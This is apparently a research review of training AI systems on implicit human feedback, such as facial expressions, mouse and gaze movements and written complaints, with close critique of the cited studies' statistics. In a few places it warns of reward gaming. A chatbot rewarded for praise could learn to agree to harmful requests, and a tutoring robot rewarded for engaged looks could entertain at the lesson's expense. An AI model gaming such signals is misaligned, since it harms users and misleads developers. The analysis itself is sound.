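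Poor image quality can also make a still face look expressive. FERGI's scores compare the highest of about 50 readings in a clip with the first. If the readings are typically off by 0.2 points in either direction and their errors are independent, the highest will be about 0.45 points too high on average, and a viewer who never moved would appear to have reacted by that amount. If a dark room doubles the typical error, the false reaction doubles too.

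This error can depend on the content, because the screen lights the viewer's face. A dark picture lights it less than a bright one, so people who did not react could appear to frown or smile more strongly at dark pictures.

Coloured light raises a similar problem. In *Food Emotional Perception and Eating Willingness Under Different Lighting Colors*, Shu, Gao and colleagues (2025) filmed 18 people tasting fried chicken and French fries under six different lights. Under warm white light, people rated the food's appearance 8.2 out of 9, and the classifier gave its highest average score for "happy" (.25). Under blue light, the rating fell to 1.6, and the classifier gave its highest average score for "sad" (.39).

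The ratings show that the light changed how the viewers felt about the food, and it may have changed the classifier's readings too. Under red light the "sad" score was .38, almost the same as under blue, although people liked the food's appearance much more (3.5). Under green light they liked it as little as under blue (1.7), but the "sad" score was only .31. Shu and colleagues suggest that hunger or a fondness for fried chicken raised the ratings under red light. The classifier may also give a face a higher "sad" score when it is red or blue.

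The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the coloured light fell on people's faces as well as on the food. The light was also very dim, at 9 to 13.5 lux, compared with 646 lux for the room's ordinary lighting. Only the "happy" scores differed significantly between the lights, so the differences in sadness may be due to chance.

A simple test would be to film a photograph of a neutral face under each light. Any change in the score would have to come from the camera or the classifier. The researchers could isolate the viewers' reactions by shining coloured light on the food and white light on the faces. Developers of image generators could also use the photograph test, by placing the photograph in front of a screen that shows pictures of different colours.

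### Concentration labelled as sadness

Even when software detects a facial movement correctly, it can label the movement with the wrong emotion. Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, filmed 35 people aged 70 or over as they answered questions from a small humanoid robot and from a person. A free classifier labelled their faces with one of seven emotions. The researchers watched the recordings and found that the labels "sad" and "disgust" often appeared while participants were trying to understand a question or think of an answer.

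They attribute this to the lowered brows of concentration. Recording action units would preserve the ambiguity, whereas the label "sad" hides it. A developer who reads "AU4 at intensity 2" can still check whether the person had just heard a difficult question.

Yamamoto and colleagues are less sceptical about the "happy" labels. The classifier labelled 14 people as happy for more than half of their conversation with the robot, and 13 for more than half of the one with the person. The researchers take this as a sign that participants accepted the robot as a conversation partner. But few participants said they wanted the robot's attention, and some commented that it was no substitute for a human. Some of the smiles may have been polite, so similar "happy" scores don't show that people liked the two conversations equally.

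### Whose faces the software reads well

The participants in the robot study were much older than the people in many expression databases. The posed clips that Dupré and colleagues used show people aged 18 to 45, and the spontaneous clips show students aged 18 to 25. Most people in both databases are White. The human standard also came from a narrow group, since all 124 observers in the study by Krumhuber and colleagues identified as White.

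An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Dupré and colleagues break their results down by program and by expression, and Wu and colleagues by dataset, but neither paper gives separate error rates by skin colour, age or sex. The rates may differ. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright window may capture too little detail in dark skin, and software could mistake the lines on an older person's forehead for a frown. The robot study had no younger participants for comparison, so it can't show whether age contributed to its "sad" labels.

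Software that makes more errors on one group than another can also make the groups seem to behave differently. In the Korean study described earlier, commercial software measured more smiling in women than in men who reported similar joy. Hand-coding some of the videos would show whether the software detected smiles equally well in men and women.

These errors matter for training because they change how much each user's preference counts. Suppose group X prefers version A of a chatbot to version B by one point, and group Y prefers B by one point. The software picks up 80% of the facial reaction in group X but only 40% in group Y.

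| Share of users in group Y | True average preference | Average preference the software measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | tie | A by 0.20 |
| 60% | B by 0.20 | A by 0.08 |
| 70% | B by 0.40 | B by 0.04 |

If Group Y makes up 60% of users, most users prefer B, but the developer would release A. Group Y would have to exceed two-thirds of users before B scored higher in the software. Per-person normalization can correct this only if the software shrinks all of a person's reactions by the same proportion.

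### Missing frames

The software can't count a reaction if the developer discards the clip. FERGI discarded any clip with more than 20% unusable frames, so turning away for just over one second out of five was enough to lose the whole clip. Losing one of the five images from a prompt also cuts the number of image pairs from ten to six.

The losses seem to have been uneven. If each image had been equally likely to drop out, about 3,400 pairs would have survived, but the final test had 3,734. More pairs survive when the lost clips come from the same sessions, as they would if some people sat in poor light or had a camera off to one side. Those people would have contributed little to the results, however strong their preferences were.

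Cameras probably miss strong reactions more often than mild ones, because people who laugh hard may throw their heads back or cover their mouths, and people disgusted by a picture may look away. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself.

Suppose 100 people see two funny pictures, and everyone's reaction to picture A scores 22. For picture B, 70 people smile slightly and score 15, while 30 laugh and score 60. The true average for B is 28.5. If 20 of the people who laughed move so much that the software discards their clips, the average for B falls to 20.6, and A appears funnier.

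Counting a missing clip as a neutral reaction would make the error worse by lowering B's average to 16.5. It is better to record how often clips are missing for each item and why. If viewers turn away from one picture three times as often as from another, that difference is evidence about the pictures, but the developer would have to watch some of the footage to find out whether people were laughing, disgusted or bored.

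## Systems that have been trained on people's facial reactions

Despite these errors, a few research groups have used facial reactions to change what a machine does. In the sketch experiment by Jaques and colleagues, viewers only had to look at drawings, and the researchers later checked the trained program against people's choices.

### A drawing program trained on smiles

The program was Sketch RNN, a neural network that had learned to draw from a large collection of people's doodles. It represents each drawing as a list of 128 numbers, which engineers call a latent vector. A random vector produces a random sketch. To get better drawings, the researchers didn't need to retrain the network that draws. They only had to find out which vectors lead to drawings that people like, in four steps:

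1. **Choosing the expressions.** In the pilot, seven people looked at a total of 30 sketches and rated their quality. Ratings rose with contentment (r = .58) and amusement (.55), and fell with concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41). The researchers therefore counted the first two as approval and the last two as disapproval.
2. **Collecting reactions.** Another 28 people looked at 334 sketches in a web app. For each sketch, software averaged the strength of each expression over the whole viewing and compared it with that person's usual expression.
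3. **Estimating value.** A second network learned to predict these scores from the latent vector alone. It did the job of a reward model.
4. **Seeking high values.** A third network learned to modify a random vector so that its predicted score went up. It could keep as much or as little of the original vector as it needed.

After that, the program could draw without anyone watching, because the third network proposed the vectors and Sketch RNN turned them into sketches.

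Jaques and colleagues had only 63 to 69 examples of each kind of drawing, such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. Each vector contained more numbers than that, so many different scoring rules could have fitted the data equally well. Even so, the drawings seemed to improve. The trained program drew more recognisable animals than the original, whose rhinoceroses were often no better than scribbles.

The researchers then ran two double-blind tests with people at home. In the first, 76 people looked at 536 sketches, and the trained program's drawings made them look more amused and less sad. The other expressions also changed in the intended direction, but those changes could be due to chance. The evidence for amusement and sadness is not strong either. Their p-values were about .02 and .045, and neither would be significant after a strict correction for testing four expressions at once.

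In the second test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches. They preferred the trained program's drawing 2,843 times (61.6%) and the original's 1,770 times. This is better evidence than the first test because the program had learned from expressions, not choices. A program trained to make people smile might do so without drawing anything they like better.

### How much of the improvement came from faces

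A correlation of .58 from 30 sketches is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about .28 to .78, which corresponds to a pair accuracy of 59% to 78%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 30 sketches had only seven viewers. For sadness, the interval starts at .05, so sad expressions may have been almost unrelated to quality. But the training used only the direction of each correlation, which the pilot measured more reliably than the size.

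The pilot's correlations are also far higher than those in FERGI, where smiling correlated with ratings at .08. Chance may explain some of the difference. But the sketches ranged from recognisable animals to scribbles, so viewers had more to react to than people comparing five images made from the same prompt.

As with the FERGI results, the 61.6% needs a wider margin of error than the published test implies, because each viewer made about 58 of the choices. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of observations:

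effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of choices, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. If ρ were .1, the 4,613 choices would be equivalent to about 680 independent ones, and the plausible range would be 58% to 65% instead of 60% to 63%. The paper also gives a total of 4,692 ratings, 79 more than the sum of the two counts. Even if all 79 had favoured the original program, viewers would still have preferred the trained program's drawings 60.6% of the time.

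It is less certain that people preferred the sketches because of what the program had learned from faces. Random vectors sometimes produce scribbles, and a network that modifies vectors might avoid some of the scribbles whatever scores it is trained on. Jaques and colleagues could have tested this by training another version in the same way on shuffled scores, with each sketch given the reaction to a different one. If that version had also beaten the original about 60% of the time, the facial reactions would explain little of the preference. Shuffled scores could just as easily have made the drawings worse, but the paper reports no such comparison. It also doesn't compare facial feedback with ratings of the same sketches, so we can't tell how many ratings would have been as useful as the recordings.

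A separate problem is that viewers may have been copying the smiles on the cats' larger faces. The choices between cats would help settle this, but the paper gives only the total for all the drawings. The crabs and rhinoceroses improved by looking more like animals, which is harder to explain by copying.

### Paying people to care about a taxi

The sketch study needed a pilot because the researchers did not know which expressions meant approval. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what their viewers wanted. They filmed 17 people, mostly computer science students, watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car.

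Each viewer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. After every session, the researchers added or took away chips according to the taxi's earnings, and at the end the viewer exchanged the chips for a gift card. Viewers could choose their taxi. The choice affected only the taxi's appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make viewers care more about how the taxi performed.

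The researchers programmed the taxi to drive badly. After each collision or pickup, it randomly chose to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. At every step it also had a 10% chance of choosing again, because the researchers expected people to react more when it did something surprising.

The viewer's pay depends on what the taxi does, so the researchers can label facial reactions without asking for ratings. When the taxi hits a parked car, the viewer loses five dollars, and the researchers label the next few seconds of video "−5". This assumes that the viewer wants the money and that their face responds to winning or losing it. However, a viewer who wants the money may still laugh because they find the crash funny.

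Two of the researchers marked every smile, frown and nod in the recordings without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones. Smiles made up a large share of the reactions but were not strongly linked to either, so a system that treated every smile as approval would have learned very little about how well the taxi was doing.

To see how much information the faces contained, all six authors tried to read them. Each author watched part of a session from every viewer, with the passengers, roadblocks and cars disguised as coloured squares, and ranked the three colours from most to least valuable. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a completely reversed one. With three objects there are three pairs, so τ converts directly into pair accuracy:

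pair accuracy = (1 + τ) / 2

The average τ was .209, which means that 60% of pairs were ranked correctly. The best reader scored .569, or 78%, and was the only one of the six whose result remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Another reader did worse than guessing. Cui and colleagues reasonably take the best reader's success as a sign that the faces contained enough information to rank the objects. But most of the readers could barely use that information, even though they had designed the experiment and knew what to look for.

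### From recorded faces to live ones

The researchers then trained a neural network to use action units and head movements to estimate how likely it was that the viewer had just seen each outcome: a gain of $6, a loss of $1 or a loss of $5. The network had no information about the taxi's position or actions, so in principle it could work for any task that people watch.

A single estimate is unreliable, but the system can combine many. There are six ways to match the three objects to the three rewards, and the system starts by treating them as equally likely. After each event, it updates its belief in each one:

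new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the reward that this match implies, given the face

If the viewer frowns when the taxi hits a red object, the network might give a 50% chance to "−5" and a 15% chance to "+6". The odds that red means −5 rather than +6 then rise by a factor of 3.3, and after three similar frowns they have risen by a factor of 37. Weak evidence therefore adds up quickly, even when it is misleading. If a viewer laughs at every crash and the network classifies the laughter as pleasure, the system will soon assign just as high a probability to the wrong answer.

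The network ranked the objects better than chance in sessions held out of its training (p = .0024), but it had trained on other sessions from the same 17 people. Viewers whom the human readers found difficult were generally difficult for the network too, which suggests that the faces themselves limited its accuracy.

The network also struggled to tell a $1 loss from a $5 one, because viewers reacted to both in much the same way. When the researchers started the system with various false beliefs in a simulation, a strong belief that swapped the two losses was the hardest to correct. A taxi that only needs to find passengers can rely on telling good from bad, but an assistant that has to choose the less serious of two mistakes would also need to tell how bad each one is.

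The live test took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the researchers ran it at home with ten friends who had not contributed training data. The taxi started with no information about which objects were valuable and changed its driving in response to the viewer's facial expressions. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven, it ended up favouring a match that put passengers first, which led to the best driving. Two of the six possible matches put passengers first, so a random guess would pick one of them about a third of the time. But the system settled firmly on passengers as the best in only three sessions.

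The friends were unpaid and did not practise driving first. Cui and colleagues suspect this made the results worse, since the friends had less reason to care about the taxi. But recruiting friends may have improved the results, because people who know the researchers might react more visibly to please them. Ten sessions are too few to estimate how often the method would work for strangers.

In the last test, 14 of the original viewers watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The network, which had never trained on reactions to a robot arm, scored each clip by how positive the viewers looked. When the scores were pooled over all the viewers, the network's ranking of eight clips correlated with the true ranking (τ = .70, p = .034), and the three clips with the highest scores all involved cans.

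This suggests that the network had learned something about how people look when they win or lose money, beyond how they look when a taxi crashes. But averaging over viewers made the task easier, the test used only eight clips, and all the viewers had appeared in the network's training data. Reactions to winning and losing small sums may also be a poor guide to how people look when they judge an essay.

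### Working out what caused a reaction

The researchers can tell from pay how much an event was worth to the viewer, but they still have to match each reaction to an event. In the taxi experiment, people usually began to react between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns and nods most often started about 1.5 seconds after the event.

A reaction can therefore belong to any event within a span of 6.4 seconds. If something happens every four seconds, that span contains 1.6 events on average, so many reactions have more than one possible cause. Early reactions are the hardest to match to an event, because the event the viewer expects may not happen. For example, a viewer may grimace as the taxi speeds towards a parked car, but the taxi may turn away at the last moment.

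Cui and colleagues used software to search for the stretch of video that gave the best predictions. The selected stretch began at the event. This kept the network from confusing anticipation with a response to the previous event, but it also discarded any useful information in the earlier reactions.

The network also had an easier task than many real systems would, because it only had to interpret moments when the taxi had hit or picked up something. When the researchers tried to train it to judge every step, for example by estimating whether the taxi had made the best possible move, it did no better than always predicting the average on any of the six measures they tried. The researchers suspect this is because the face looks nearly the same from one step to the next while the correct answer changes. A chatbot's reply is more like these ordinary steps than like a crash, since nothing marks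 the sentence that pleased or annoyed the reader.

An older solution comes from TAMER, a method in which a person trains an agent by pressing buttons for good and bad behaviour. TAMER spreads each button press over several recent actions, according to how long people usually take to respond. An action that lasted from b to a seconds before the press receives this share of the credit:

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

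where f describes how likely each delay is. Suppose that each action lasts one second, and that people respond within one second 20% of the time, after one to two seconds 50% of the time, and after two to three seconds 30% of the time. A press worth one point then gives 0.2 points to the latest action, 0.5 to the one before and 0.3 to the one before that.

The same rule could apply to smiles. If actions occur in varying order, the points that go to the wrong action are mostly random error. But if a chatbot always asks a question just before it tells a joke, the question will receive part of the credit for every laugh, and the chatbot may learn to ask more questions. More data would not fix this, because the question and the joke always come together.

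Developers can avoid most of the problem by showing one item at a time, as the studies of sketches and generated images did. They then only need to know which item was on the screen, although they still can't tell which part of it caused the reaction. For sketches, Jaques and colleagues suggest finding out by matching changes in the viewer's face to the pen strokes as they appear.

### People who teach with their faces

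People can also make expressions on purpose to teach a machine. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes using TAMER to train a character in a version of the Super Mario video game, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The analysis included 498 of the visitors.

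The researchers told about half of these trainers that happy and sad expressions would also count as rewards and punishments, but the character learned only from the keys. About half also saw a leaderboard that compared their score with those of the family or friends training in the same room.

Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed from two seconds of video around the press. They tested it on people who were not in the training data.

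| What trainers experienced | Number of trainers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Told that expressions also count | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Told that expressions count, with leaderboard | 154 | 78% |

Random guessing scored about 50%. Telling people to use their faces raised accuracy by four or five points, and the researchers found that it made them exaggerate. The leaderboard raised accuracy by seven or eight points, even among people who had no reason to think their expressions mattered. Competition may have made people care more about the game, but it may also have given them something else to react to. Someone who sees their brother overtake them might grimace and press the punishment key, and the network would then be detecting frustration with the leaderboard as well as an opinion of what the character did.

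These figures are higher than the 59% for generated images, but the task was different. The trainers had already decided to give feedback and were pressing a key as the camera filmed them. Li and colleagues did not test whether the network could recognise approval when someone was only watching, or whether it could tell when a person had no opinion.

The researchers simulated a character learning from the predictions instead of the keys. With the trainers from the first three rows of the table, it did only slightly better than with random feedback. With the fourth group, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the actual keys in the same simplified form. Both scores are low, since finishing a single level is worth 100 points. The researchers nevertheless call the results close and conclude that a character can learn from facial feedback alone.

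The score may also be the wrong measure. Many trainers first taught the character to run to the end of the level, which earns the most points, but later tried to teach it something else, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns none. A character that did what its trainer wanted could therefore score lower.

The simulation also made learning from faces easier, because it used them only when the trainer had pressed a key, so the keys still determined which moments counted. It replayed games in which the character had been learning from the real key presses, so the trainers never saw or reacted to what a character trained on their faces would do. Li and colleagues say that a proper test would need a new experiment with live feedback, and that they were not ready to run one.

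Deliberate expressions are easier to interpret, because if everyone agrees that a smile means "good", the system doesn't have to distinguish pleased smiles from polite or frustrated ones. But the feedback is then explicit and takes effort, which removes much of the reason for using faces. Li and colleagues didn't let trainers practise beforehand because they worried the trainers would tire of making expressions.

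Cui and colleagues say their system is, to their knowledge, the first to learn from people who had not been asked to teach or react. The sketch study has a similar claim, but the web address of its app contained the words "facial feedback for AI", so some participants may have guessed how their smiles would be used.

### A grip, a language lesson and a game of chess

Deliberate expressions make more sense for people who can't easily use their hands. *Face Valuing* (2016), by Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, tested them on a task where an agent had to choose the right grip. As Li and colleagues describe it, the agent learned to predict future reward from the user's face, so a frown could signal a mistake before the user had to correct it. This uses early reactions, which the taxi system ignored. The user didn't have to give as much explicit feedback, and the agent adapted quickly when the user's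 preference changed. But the experiment had only one user, who was well trained in making the expressions.

Gordon and colleagues (2016) tried facial feedback over a much longer period, two months, with a robot that helped 34 preschool children learn a second language. Software estimated from each child's face how pleasant the experience was and how engaged the child seemed. The robot learned which ways of encouraging the child produced the highest weighted sum of the two scores, with the weights fixed. Li and colleagues report that it came to treat different children differently.

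This shows that facial reactions can shape a machine's behaviour outside a laboratory, but not that the children learned more. A child can look engaged because the robot is entertaining, and a robot rewarded for engaged looks could learn to entertain even when that makes the lesson worse. The weights also matter, because they set how much pleasure the robot may give up for more attention, and a developer chose them in advance.

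Li and colleagues also describe a robot that played chess with children and used a different reward. It compared how a child seemed to feel before and after it tried to be supportive, and learned from the change, so it would get no reward for a child who was already cheerful. However, a child might have looked happier because of the robot's encouragement or because they had just captured its queen.

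### Hume AI and learning from expression

The best-known commercial claims about this kind of training come from Hume AI, a New York company founded by Alan Cowen, a former Google scientist. In 2024 it released a voice assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface. Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming* quotes Cowen criticising "superficial human ratings" and saying Hume's AI instead learns from "proxies of human happiness". The company said its assistant was the first trained to increase users' satisfaction over time.

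Cowen's argument depends on the idea that people prefer whatever will make them happier, more amused or more awed, as he said in an interview for Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*. If so, a perfect measurement of emotion would also measure preference perfectly. But people often choose things that don't make them feel good, such as honest criticism of their work. In the advertising studies, viewers smiled less at sad commercials but liked them at least as much as the others.

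Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, a profile of the company, says that its "reinforcement learning from human expression" improves the model's output according to the qualities people prefer in a voice. This description is narrower than the method's name, which suggests a system that learns from users' smiles and tone of voice. The company describes the training of EVI 3, a later version of its assistant, in almost the same terms as the profile. Developers can ask listeners which voices they prefer.

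An earlier product came closer to facial feedback. In its 2024 funding announcement, Hume AI described "Custom Models", which used measurements of people's expressions to predict their preferences. Feng and colleagues tested the same kind of prediction on generated images, but Hume AI's description in the announcement did not include an accuracy figure.

Hume's current business relies heavily on the ratings that Cowen criticised. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that a reward for emotional quality has to come from a large collection of audio labelled by many different people. It also says developers should keep this reward separate from the reward for completing the task, so that a model can't make up for failing to help someone by sounding warm. Keeping the rewards separate would be a sensible precaution for a reward based on faces too.

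In January 2026, the company announced that Cowen had joined Google, which had also licensed some of Hume AI's technology, and that a new chief executive would expand its work for other AI companies (Hume AI, 2026). That work includes a "voice gym" for reinforcement learning. The company offers ratings of hundreds of thousands of audio samples in as little as four hours, and its *Human Feedback API* lets developers ask listeners questions such as how natural a voice sounds. These listeners give explicit feedback about a recording, and nobody measures how their own faces or voices change while they listen.

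Ratings of audio are also noisy. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 prompts to compare people's preferences for the same content as text and as speech. Preferences were about equally reliable in both formats, but reaching an intraclass correlation of .80 required averaging about nine raters. By a standard formula for the effect of averaging, a single rater's reliability would be only about .31. Cowen was therefore right that individual ratings are error-prone, but this doesn't show that expressions are any better.

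Hume has published a good deal of evidence about voices. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* presents a benchmark for voice models that the company developed from more than a million ratings. In October 2026, Hume also published an article on how it developed and evaluated its software for measuring expressions in the face and voice, but accurate measurement alone would not show which answers users preferred.

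Hume AI's overview of its own research, *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*, lists the benchmark and studies of how listeners interpret laughs, sighs and tone of voice. It does not list an experiment that trained one model on users' facial reactions and another on their ratings, then asked people which model they preferred.

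## How facial reactions compare with other feedback

We can compare facial feedback with other kinds only indirectly, because there is no direct test of faces against ratings as training data. Researchers usually evaluate other signals by comparing them with ratings, but people often disagree with one another about which output is better, and sometimes with their own earlier choices.

### How consistent people's choices are

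*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, collects earlier figures on how often people agree about which of two chatbot answers is better. People agreed 81% of the time on a set of test questions called MT-Bench, and 66% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous chatbots. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, agreement between annotators was close to 80%.

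Such figures depend heavily on how researchers treat ties. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that a widely reported agreement of about 80% between language models and crowd workers falls to about 60% when the data include ties and inconsistent judgements. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-written research ideas gave the same verdict in only 44% of cases, but opposite verdicts in only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they therefore agreed at most 81% of the time (44 out of 54).

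Two people may also disagree because their tastes differ, which is not an error. A face shows one person's reaction, so a better comparison is how often that person makes the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this with questions from participants' own ChatGPT histories. Participants compared two answers to each question, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their first choices.

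They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first called "much better", but only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better". With so few people and pairs, the 68% could easily be off by ten points or more. The researchers had also picked pairs with large differences, so people may be less consistent about ordinary pairs. However, a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" seems to count as not repeating a choice, so people probably reversed fewer than 32% of their choices outright.

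### The limit this puts on other signals

If people's recorded choices contain errors, even a perfect signal will sometimes disagree with them. Suppose that each recorded choice matches the person's stable preference with probability q, and that errors on the two occasions are unrelated. The two choices then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 68% gives q = .80, so a signal that always identified the stable preference would appear to be right only 80% of the time. For a signal whose true accuracy is a, and whose errors are unrelated to the errors in the choices, the measured accuracy is

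aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

The table applies both formulas. For the two rows that compare different people, it treats every difference in taste as an error.

| Source of the choices | Agreement | Measured accuracy of a perfect signal | Measured accuracy of a signal that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, MT-Bench | 81% | 89% | 66% |
| Same person, "much better" | 74% | 85% | 64% |
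| Same person, all pairs | 68% | 80% | 62% |
| Different people, Chatbot Arena | 66% | 78% | 61% |
| Same person, "slightly better" | 59% | 71% | 58% |

The 59% accuracy measured for faces in FERGI therefore understates how well faces reflect preference. If participants' rankings were as inconsistent as expected from the 68% figure, the true accuracy would be about 66%. It could be higher still, because ranking five images produces many pairs that are close in rank, and people are least consistent when their preference is slight.

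The correction could also be too generous. FERGI's participants rated each image seconds after the camera filmed their reaction, so a passing mood could have affected both the reaction and the rating. Some predictions from facial reactions would then match choices that the person would not make again three days later.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Reading behaviour is another source of feedback that takes no extra effort. Chang and colleagues built a dataset called IFLLM by having 59 crowd workers ask chatbots about topics they had heard of but didn't know well. In the main comparison, two models answered each question side by side. The website recorded each worker's mouse position about ten times a second and used their webcam to estimate where on the page they were looking. Workers then said which answer they preferred, giving 695 pairs.

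The researchers turned these recordings into more than 100 features, such as how far a worker had read and how long they spent on each answer. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which answer a worker preferred. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and were more likely to finish reading them.

Models that had only the text were right about 55% of the time, including both models trained on these pairs and a much larger general-purpose model that wasn't. The random forest reached 64.2% with its 50 most useful features.

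That figure may be too high because the researchers used all the data to pick the best 50 features before running five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on four-fifths of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The test pairs had therefore already influenced which features were chosen. With 695 pairs, a useless feature will typically correlate with preference at about .04 by chance, and this method favours the features with the largest chance correlations. Those features then appear to work on the test pairs because the same pairs produced the correlations.

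The random forest that used every feature did not have this problem, and its accuracy was 60.7%. Removing useless features may have really improved accuracy, so the fair figure is probably between 60.7% and 64.2%. The researchers could measure it by choosing the features again within each training set. They also don't report keeping each worker's pairs together when they split the data. If the same people appeared in training and testing, accuracy for new users could be lower. FERGI's 59% comes from a stricter test in this respect, because FERGI always tested on people left out of training.

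### Training on the predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models. They first trained each model to imitate the chatbots' answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers from before and after DPO on a scale from 1 to 10. The gain is the average score after DPO minus the average score before.

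| Source of the preferences | Pair accuracy | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The standard error of each gain is about 0.05. The paper's main result, an increase from 0.12 to 0.35, compares text with mouse movements alone. Adding gaze slightly improved pair accuracy but reduced the gain from training to 0.19, which is not clearly better than text. Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined model learned from noise in the gaze recordings.

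The researchers trained on the two kinds of feedback differently, so the results also don't show that mouse movements reveal preferences better than people's own choices do. The predictions from mouse movements came with a confidence level, so the researchers could use a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. They used ordinary DPO for the workers' choices, which had no confidence level.

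A small check with human judges supports part of the result. For 30 prompts, crowd workers gave higher overall scores to one model's answers after it was trained on gaze and mouse predictions. They didn't score the models trained on mouse movements alone, which had the largest gain. The correlation between two workers' overall scores was only .25.

Mouse movements have their own systematic errors. People have to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it, so the signal works better for long answers than short ones. A reader may also linger on an answer because it is confusing. In this experiment, the models' answers became about 11% shorter after training on mouse movements, even though these errors could have taught the models to write longer ones.

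The random forest needs a recording of someone reading both answers before it can predict which one they prefer, so each new round of training needs new readers. The sketch study avoided this by training a second network to predict viewers' reactions from the drawing.

### Written reactions in chat logs

Users also react in words, for example by thanking the chatbot or pointing out a mistake. Unlike a frown, a written complaint can identify the problem. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi studied these reactions in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative.

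Software has trouble finding this feedback. In fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback. Praise also doesn't always mean the response was good. In LMSYS, some users praised the chatbot for agreeing to harmful requests, so a chatbot rewarded for praise would learn to agree to more of them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions where the original answer had drawn a complaint. It wrote one set using the complaint and the original answer, and another from the question alone. They trained two older language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set and compared the results on the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly simple questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

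| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

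### Whether the feedback or the evaluation is at fault

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful but that the usual evaluation doesn't show this. They asked language models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it.

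They then had another language model judge which revision was better overall, and it tended to prefer the ones written without feedback. This was sometimes reasonable, since both revisions might have fixed the problem. So the researchers looked at just the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed it. The judge chose that revision in just 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, with ties counted as mistakes. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seems to be why the judge preferred them.

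This could explain part of the earlier result. Liu and colleagues also compared new answers directly, using a reward model as the judge. When the reward model was not given the complaint, it scored the answers written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time. GPT-4 scored both of their benchmarks, so a similar bias may have affected those results too.

But the reply doesn't show whether training on complaints helps, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and didn't train a model. They also had a language model judge whether each problem was fixed, and it could see the user's feedback. It may therefore have credited answers for following the feedback even when the user was wrong. On real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of .24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

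An explanation based on judge bias must also account for why training on complaints helped on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench. Judges may miss more corrections on harder tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was worse at recognising corrections to problems it could not fix without feedback. Researchers could test this explanation by training models with and without the complaints and having people check whether the original faults return. This would be laborious, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing long answers in detail was very hard for their annotators.

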